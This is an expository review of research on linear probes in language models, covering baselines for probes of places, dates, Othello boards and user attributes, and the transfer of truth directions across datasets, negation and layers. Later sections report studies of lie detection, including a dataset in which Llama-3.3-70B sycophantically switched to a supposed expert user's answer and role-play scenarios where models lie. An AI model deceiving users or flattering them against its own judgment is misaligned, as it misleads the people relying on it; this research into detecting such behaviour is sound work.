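Garg computed floors for four well-known claims about what models represent. The table gives accuracy for the board, truth and user attributes, and R² for places and dates. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse. Where a cell has two probe scores, they are for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B.

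| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates, US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Coordinates, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
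| Publication date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
| Othello board, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, black/white/empty, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, number comparisons to Spanish | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age, gender, education, status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | −0.24 to 0.27 |

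**Places and dates.** In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through Llama-2 models. They fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token. Garg's baseline for these probes uses only spelling. It scores 0.61 for places worldwide, presumably because place names look different in different languages, but the probes close most of the gap between that and a perfect score.

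For New York, by contrast, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's score of 0.36 lies inside the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Many of the names contain a borough or a number. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better score as a hint that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of single cities, but it may equally mean that larger models make better use of the boroughs and numbers in the names.

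In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% to 29% on an untrained network with random weights. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is right up to 99.6% of the time if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move.

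Garg's floor is computed from who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. When the labels are the absolute colours (black, white and empty), the floor's accuracy is 0.80, higher than the linear probe's, so disc placement is enough to explain that probe's accuracy. In the relative encoding, the linear probe covers 92% of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy, all of which comes from flips. Garg also tried conditional probing, which trains one probe on the simple inputs and the activations together to measure what the activations contribute. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for the absolute colours and by 0.18 for the relative ones.

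The nonlinear probe for absolute colours is harder to judge. Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, whose error of 1.7% would put the normalised score above 0.9. But they split positions at random rather than by game, which may have lowered their error.

The choice of floor can change the conclusion. A floor that uses only the move number and the location of the square scores 0.62, and against that floor the linear probe for absolute colours covers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg recommends reporting several floors, each adding information to the one before.

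**User attributes.** *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. A text classifier does about as well on the same conversations, even when given only the user's messages. Language models wrote these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was designed to reveal it. Because the text classifier scores so high, a difference of one or two points changes the normalised score greatly, and the raw scores are the better comparison.

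When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned one model's writing style. Garg gives no probe scores for this test, so the probes might transfer better. The result also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. The dashboard study compared the model's inferences with what 19 real participants reported about themselves, which is closer to the right test, but the sample was very small.

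Such high floors are not unusual. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for answers that tell users what they want to hear. On Gemma-3-12B's answers, a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probe's AUROC. One way to gain headroom is to make the wording deliberately misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this in 220 queries and probed for the capabilities each one requires. The stronger text baselines got about 62% right and the probes got 79%. That gain of about 17 points is about 45% of the headroom if the ceiling is 100%.

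### When the new data carry less information

A probe's score can also fall because the new data reveal less about the target, even if the representation is as good as before. Garg built an experiment in which the ceiling on the probe's score can be calculated exactly. Small transformers receive the results of several simulated studies of one effect and have to estimate the effect, as in a meta-analysis. Study i reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², a measure of the estimate's noise. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer is not given and has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. The best weight for study i is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights.

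The floor is how well the reported sampling variances alone predict this target. Garg then shifts the data to raise sampling noise's median share of the total variance from 0.31 to 0.71, which makes the estimates less informative about τ².

| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

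The raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling fell even further, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. The lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation broke down. The transformers' own estimates did get much worse, with squared error 12 to 15 times as large as before. That was 2.1 to 2.6 times the error of an ideal method that knows τ², whereas on the original data their error was at most 3% above the ideal. Some of this excess is unavoidable for any model that has to infer τ².

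Real text datasets almost never have a known ceiling, and setting it to 1 brings the problem back. In this experiment, doing so would make the normalised score fall from 0.64 to 0.34. For most language-model probes, normalising therefore corrects for a change in how much the wording reveals about the target, but not for the target becoming harder to infer. The model's own accuracy on the new task can partly substitute for the missing ceiling.

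The floor can also differ between datasets. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, on four datasets. The probe scored 0.81 on one, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13, so it recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

### Fixed word vectors in place of activations

Counts of words and characters contain no knowledge of the world beyond what the training labels teach, but word vectors do. Systems such as GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in billions of words of text. The list is the same in every sentence, so "sharp" has the same vector in "sharp pain" and "sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published analyses with the average of these vectors in place of the model's activations.

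| Target | Measure | Word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Sentences about pain, against controls | AUROC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Each of 12 emotions, against the others | AUROC | 0.84–0.88 | no matching score |

The emotion row has no direct comparison because the original stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, are not public. Barenholtz used stories that another model wrote under the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion but still allowed the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. Even directions built from the emotion words alone, without any stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. For pain, an independent review had found that keyword baselines reached at most 0.73 on the main set of sentences, and concluded that wording does not explain the separation. Word vectors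 closed about half of the gap between that baseline and the models, so a weak baseline can make wording seem less predictive than it is.

The language models' lead on places comes mostly from getting the country right. Predicting each place's location as the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlate with true latitude at 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2-7B's predictions do contain some information about position within a country, but a high overall R² is poor evidence of this.

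Barenholtz also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which represents a particular place or person rather than the words in a name. These vectors scored 0.79 on coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same items. If they are used as the floor, Llama-2-7B closes about half of the gap between the floor and a perfect score on coordinates, and about a tenth on year of death. This floor is generous because each vector is already matched to the right place or person, which the model has to work out from the name, and because the vectors and the place names both come from Wikipedia.

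*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the geometry of time and space in word vectors to simple statistics of which words occur together, and finds that the same predictions carry over to larger language models. On that account, word vectors and language models both have something like a map because both learned from the same statistics. A high word-vector floor is therefore compatible with a real representation in the model, but the probe's accuracy can't show that the model has learned more than those word associations.

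### Leaving out whole countries and continents

Gurnee and Tegmark worried that their probes might detect which country a place is in rather than its coordinates. If a model had one feature per country, a probe could predict latitude by adding up those features, each weighted by its country's latitude. The probe would then appear to find a map in the model, even though the geometry came from the probe's training labels.

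Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time when training their probes, and for the other datasets one state, borough, century, decade or year. They measured proximity error, which for a given place is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error on a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states and from 0.262 to 0.433 for New York boroughs, but only from 0.115 to 0.119 for centuries. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

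Barenholtz removed whole continents, and for historical figures whole blocks of death years. These are the R² values over all the held-out predictions:

| | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, continent held out | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.31 | −0.22 |
| Longitude, continent held out | −0.89 | −0.94 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
| Year of death, period held out | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

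On held-out continents, every representation did worse than always guessing the average. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for all places under a random split. The Wikipedia article vectors also failed, scoring −0.03 and −0.68 on the coordinates and −0.27 on years.

The two studies are compatible. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, so the probe can place it between them, but with a missing continent the probe has to extrapolate. Proximity error is also less strict than R², because it only compares distances with those of other predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark's test lacks a baseline, since neither study ran word vectors on the held-out countries. We therefore don't know how much of the 0.164 depends on the language model.

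The language models do better than the word vectors on held-out periods, though their R² is low. For deaths between 1600 and 1814, with training data from before and after that period, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years and GloVe's was 183.

### What the baselines cannot explain

The language models still clearly outperform word vectors on several tests. On the full set of places and figures, Llama-2-7B beats GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41 in R². For places with a Wikipedia vector, its median error is about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Word vectors only weakly separate painful situations from intense positive ones (AUROC 0.66 to 0.71), while the original study reports that all 25 of its language models separate them. Barenholtz accepts these differences and doesn't claim that language models lack world models. A better model of word associations might explain part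 of the lead, since averaging word vectors discards word order.

This kind of baseline does not apply to causal findings. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted for a song, a film and a book by fixing a single neuron at different values. Nanda and colleagues edited the Othello model's activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions to flip one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had made similar edits with their nonlinear probes, and the predicted moves followed the edited board even when no legal game could reach it.

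## Transferring a probe between datasets: truth directions

Truth is one of the properties researchers have tested most often for transfer, and their results conflict. They usually report a transfer matrix. To build one, they split each dataset into training and test parts, fit one probe on each training part, and score every probe on every test part. In this invented matrix, each score is an AUROC for separating true statements from false ones.

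| Trained on | Cities | Negated cities | Translations | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Negated cities | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Translations | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Sums | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The diagonal holds the held-out scores, which measure how well a probe separates true statements from false ones in the dataset it was trained on. For sums this score is only 0.85, so a transferred probe that scored 0.80 there would have lost little. The cities probe does nearly as well on translations as the translations probe, but it ranks false statements above true ones on negated cities and is close to chance on sums. Its average over the three other datasets is 0.51, which on its own would make the probe look useless.

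Transfer can also be asymmetric. The sums probe scores 0.80 on cities, while the cities probe scores 0.55 on sums. Measuring the angle between the two probes will miss this, because the angle is the same whichever probe you start from.

### The dispute over negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B, using whichever of five layers did best on the test topics. The same kind of network scored 54% when trained on activations from BERT, an earlier language model, which suggests that the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true.

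They also tried the classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had generated. Accuracy at layer 28 was only 64%, although the AUROC was 0.76. They then used 30% of these statements to choose a new cut-off, about 0.88 instead of 0.5. This brought accuracy on the rest to 71%, so part of the loss in accuracy came from a misplaced cut-off.

Few of the training statements contained a "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B, a larger model with 60 layers. They tested it on scientific facts and on negated versions of them, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

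| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| last | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

For the last column, the training data included the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. The probes had been trained on both the facts and the word "not", but never on the two together, and they still did little better than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training sets.

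A probe that scored 0.82 on the facts and ignored "not" would score about 0.18 on the negated facts. The observed scores lie between 0.18 and chance. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the probes ranked many negated statements backwards or scored most of them on the same side of the cut-off.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from an obvious confound, the probability of the text. In their statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the statement. In the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". They also trained probes on ordinary text that ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where true statements tend to be more probable, and worse than chance on some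 datasets where true statements tend to be less probable.

Their truth probes generalized much further. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, every type of probe transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, and this transfer far exceeded the text-only floor.

Marks and Tegmark also proposed dealing with negation by training a probe on statements together with their opposites. When the training data includes both cities and negated cities, the association between "Paris" and "France" doesn't help the probe, because it goes with opposite labels in the two datasets. Training on opposites did improve average transfer. For cities, though, most of the gain came on other negated statements, so the probe may have learned only how to handle "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is better evidence that the probe is general, because the other datasets don't resemble number comparisons.

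They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers on a new dataset by adding directions fitted on cities and negated cities to Llama-2-13B's activations on false Spanish statements. They measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the statement like a true one. Adding the difference between the average activations on true and false statements moved the answer by 0.85. A logistic regression direction moved it by only 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classify these statements about equally well. But the difference between the average activations on likely and unlikely text moved it by 0.70, so a strong effect on one new dataset is weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

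### One direction for truth and one that flips

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions. The first, t_G, points from false to true whatever the form of the statement. The second, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In a simplified version, the step from the average false activation to the average true one is

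affirmative statements: t_G + t_P

negated statements: t_G − t_P

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths g and p. A probe fitted on affirmative statements then points along t_G + t_P, and it separates negated statements by

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = g² − p²

If p is larger than g, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If they are equal, it performs at chance, and if g is larger, it transfers. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in Llama-2-13B. The truth directions for the cities and negated cities datasets point opposite ways in early layers, become roughly perpendicular in later layers, and finally line up.

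Bürger and colleagues built a probe that estimates both directions from affirmative and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that the probe is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on 52 role-play scenarios in which the model itself lies. Logistic regression is 79% accurate (± 8 points) on the same scenarios. When asked, Bürger said they couldn't rule out that t_G is a mixture of several features that might not occur together in other data.

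### What it means to recover 80% of the accuracy

Another 2024 study, posted on an online forum, trained 1,440 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, one for each combination of eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on all the datasets. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy on datasets they had not been trained on. The best probe recovered 92.8%.

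Recovered accuracy is the probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the best accuracy that any of the study's probes reached on it. This puts hard and easy datasets on one scale, but it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. That is 50% on most of the datasets, where the test was whether a correct answer scored above an incorrect one.

| Reference accuracy | Share that guessing recovers | Accuracy needed to recover 80% |
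|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 53% | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 63% | 0.64 |
| 0.65 | 77% | 0.52 |

On a dataset where the best probe's accuracy, the reference, is 0.65, a probe needs only 0.52 to reach the 80% mark, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. With a reference of 0.95, the mark rises to 0.76, but that is still only 58% of the way from chance to the reference. The 36% also doesn't mean that 36% of methods work, because it is a share of a grid in which many probes differ only by a few layers.

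Most tests in the study compared two answers to the same question, which cancels anything the answers share, such as topic. Ranking unrelated statements is harder. Grouping the datasets by how well probes transferred between them produced three clusters, which match the three papers the datasets came from. Each paper used its own prompt format, so transfer probably depended on format as well as truth.

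### Does the layer or the model decide?

The studies so far mostly fitted probes at one layer or a few. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted them at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain city statements ("The city of Paris is in France") separate true from false almost perfectly on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, the same probes rank false ones above true ones in layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0, but transfer well in the middle layers.

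Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounts for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounts for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounts for more. This is the change in sign that g² − p² predicts. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing. Researchers who probed only layer 7 would thus draw the opposite conclusion about the same model from those who probed only layer 20.

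Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed the failure to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a pass if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics passed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
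| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The four kinds of probe scored about the same from Llama-2-13B-chat upwards. Bao and colleagues argue from this that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. But the threshold for success is very low, since a score of 0.51 passes. Scores of 0.49 and 0.02 both count as failures, although a probe that scores 0.02 would be almost perfect if its sign were reversed.

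The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues picked one layer per model, where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruct version. The same model might have passed all six topics a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues also report strong transfer between plain, negated and paired city facts in all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller than the Llama-2-7B that failed everywhere. Gemma-2-2B is a newer model and cities are an easy topic, so capability may still matter. Testing the eight models in the table at every layer would largely settle whether the choice of layer or capability explains the failures.

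Layer choice doesn't explain everything either. Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of LLaMA-30B, where transfer to negated statements should have recovered if that model resembles Llama-3.1-8B. They used an older model, a nonlinear probe and messier statements, and any of these could explain the failed transfer.

### Harder statements and added instructions

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements also work on pairs joined by "and" or "or", usually better for "and". Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder in small steps while staying with the same city facts. Their counting statements read, for example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". They also used sums with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. These are some of the results at layer 25:

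| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Plain, negated and paired city facts | 0.96 |
| Counting in lists of two cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.57 |
| Counting in lists of five cities | Counting in lists of five | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three | below 0.65 |

The success in the first row is striking because sums and city facts have almost nothing in common on the surface. The second and third rows show a failure of transfer, because a linear probe can read truth from the five-city lists but a probe trained on the two-city lists does not. With two cities, the model doesn't need to count, since it can check whether both are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested on lists of the same length, the score fell between two and three cities and barely fell further at four and five.

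The fourth row is harder to interpret. True and false sums with three operations overlap heavily in the activations, so any probe would have difficulty separating them, and Poulis and colleagues didn't measure whether the model can judge such sums. The harder statements are also longer, and length alone could change the activations. Other researchers draw the boundary by the kind of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) instead of difficulty.

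Adding instructions to the prompt also affects how well probes transfer. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and paired city facts, the truth directions found with these instructions were almost perpendicular to those found without them. Probes trained without the instructions lost much of their accuracy at some layers when applied to activations from prompts that included them. But when the instructions were used throughout, transfer between tasks improved in some cases. The probe for one-operation sums went from 0.96 to 1.0 on city facts, and the probe for two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96.

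Several control prompts help to show why. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. A meaningless opening sentence with the same "Answer:" at the end shifted the directions less and didn't improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions stayed close to the original ones. The change seems to need both a question about correctness and a point at which the model is about to reply. A probe at that point may be detecting the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give, which would look similar for sums and cities. If so, the instruction improves transfer partly by changing what the probe measures. The effect also depends on the model family, and in the Gemma models the gain appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

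### The truth of a statement or the correctness of an answer

Most of these probes classify statements that the researcher wrote. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, instead predicted whether the model's own answer was right. They had Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, used another model to grade the answers, and trained a linear probe for each dataset on the activation at the end of the answer. Their matrix has training tasks as columns and test tasks as rows, the reverse of the layout above.

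Probes transferred among three datasets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those and biology questions or two sets of maths problems. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), while the pair from two trivia datasets that transferred well was above 0.7. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the angles, but a correlation of this size doesn't establish that.

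The word "orthogonal" in the title is also too strong. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so two probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 are far more similar than chance would make them. A fairer comparison would be the cosine between two probes fitted on separate halves of one dataset, which would also be below 1. Training on the six other tasks together didn't close the gap, though Liu, Chen and colleagues got better results by pooling more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

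The losses are serious for someone who wants to filter out wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to let through at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task the probe hadn't seen. An ordinary cut-off let through 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious method lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

A probe for the truth of given statements and a probe for the correctness of a model's own answers may detect different things. Suppose a model has learned the mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer. A probe that detects what the model treats as true should score the answer as true, but the label for a correctness probe is "wrong". To predict that label, the correctness probe has to rely on something else, such as signs of uncertainty in the model, and those signs may well differ between a trivia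 question and a long calculation. If this is right, a probe trained on statements should work best on falsehoods that the model can recognise, and less well on mistakes that the model treats as true.

The published results fit that pattern. Bürger and colleagues' probe reached 95% accuracy on deliberate lies. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on statements that OPT-6.7B generated without being prompted to lie. Bao and colleagues used a probe trained on statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, which raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. That corresponds to keeping about 93% of the right answers and removing about 35% of the wrong ones. These studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

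Bao and colleagues' other test used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers from the benchmark rather than the model. Probes trained on simple statements had a higher AUROC on these questions than probes trained on the questions themselves, so the diagonal of a transfer matrix, where a probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, isn't always the best score. The result also means that moving from statements to questions and answers needn't hurt transfer, as long as the probe is applied to answers the model didn't generate.

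The two kinds of study are easiest to compare on arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 25, Poulis and colleagues' probe for the truth of simple sums scored 0.96 on city facts. Azizian and colleagues tested the same model at almost the same depth, three quarters of the way through its layers, and report results like those for Qwen, where the maths probes differed from the general-knowledge ones. Some of the contrast is probably because Poulis and colleagues probed given statements, while Azizian and colleagues probed the model's own answers. The material may also contribute, since word problems require more than bare equations.

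But the distinction can't explain the whole disagreement. Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts and the five-city lists are statements that researchers wrote, and transfer to them failed. Azizian and colleagues' trivia datasets consist of the model's own answers, and transfer between them succeeded. Measuring how much the distinction matters would require training both kinds of probe on the same questions, at the same layer of one model, and testing each on statements and on the model's own answers, which none of these studies did.

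## Telling an absent general direction from one the probe missed

When a truth probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe missed. The failure shows only that the direction the probe learned does not work on the second dataset. Training finds whatever direction best separates the true statements from the false ones in its dataset, and that direction can mix a component shared with other datasets and one specific to the training dataset.

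Suppose activations have only three dimensions. In each of three domains, going from false statements to true ones shifts the average activation by:

domain A: (1, 2, 0)

domain B: (1, −2, 0)

domain C: (0, 0, 1)

Half the statements in each domain are true, and activations scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. A probe trained on A learns the direction (1, 2, 0). The dot product of this direction with B's shift is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe ranks B's false statements above its true ones. If a probe trains on A and B together, the second dimension cancels out, leaving (1, 0, 0), which separates true statements from false ones in both domains. The dot product of this pooled direction with C's shift is 0, so the pooled probe does no better than chance on C. The table gives the AUROCs.

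| Trained on | Direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A and B | (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | (2, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The probe trained on A fails on B because it missed the component that A and B share, and it fails on C because C has nothing in common with either. In the last row, a probe trained on all three domains beats chance on each of them, even though no component is common to all three. Its direction is a sum of the one for A and B and the one for C.

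### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that researchers have often concluded that a model lacks a general truth direction when their probe had missed it. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in all domains to some that work in only one.

They tested five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Peter Pan can fly) and ethical. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to generate about 1,200 statements for each type except the ethical one, for which they took 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark. They also built two datasets of lies.

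For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions with a message from a user, supposedly an expert, who favoured one answer. They counted the model as lying if it switched from its own answer to the user's, which Llama-3.3-70B did in 8.5% of cases. In the matching honest example, the user favoured the answer the model had already given.

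For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

Ying and colleagues' main probes are logistic regressions on Llama-3.3-70B's activations at layer 33, averaged over the response. Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A single probe trained on all domains did about as well in each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that the single-domain probes had missed them.

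The two failures have different explanations. A score of 0.28 means the probe ranks ordinary statements backwards. This would be expected if it partly detects literal truth, since its training data labels true statements as lies. The sycophancy dataset has a confound because its honest examples never show the model resisting a user, so lying always coincides with the user having named a different answer. A probe could learn to detect that disagreement instead of the lie, and would then have little to detect in plain statements.

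The choice of layer may also matter, as Poulis and colleagues found for negated statements. Layer 33 was best for transfer among the five truth types, but it may not be best for transfer to lying.

### Measuring how similar two probes are

The usual cosine similarity treats all dimensions of an activation alike. Ying and colleagues instead weight them by how much the test data vary. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, their measure is

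cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. Take two probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes disagree only about a dimension in which the data barely move.

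The weighted cosine between a transferred probe and the target's own probe explains 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explains 56%. The ordinary cosine between the definitional and empirical probes is near zero, yet the definitional probe scores 0.99 on empirical statements. Nearly orthogonal probes are therefore weak evidence that a model stores truth separately for each task, which weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from the angles between probes.

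An R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. The term wᵀΣw is the variance of a probe's scores on the test data, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of the target's own probe will separate the target's classes about as well.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derive the exact relation between the AUROC and the weighted cosine. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread within a class. If the classes are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the target's own probe separates the classes very widely, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²).

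| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

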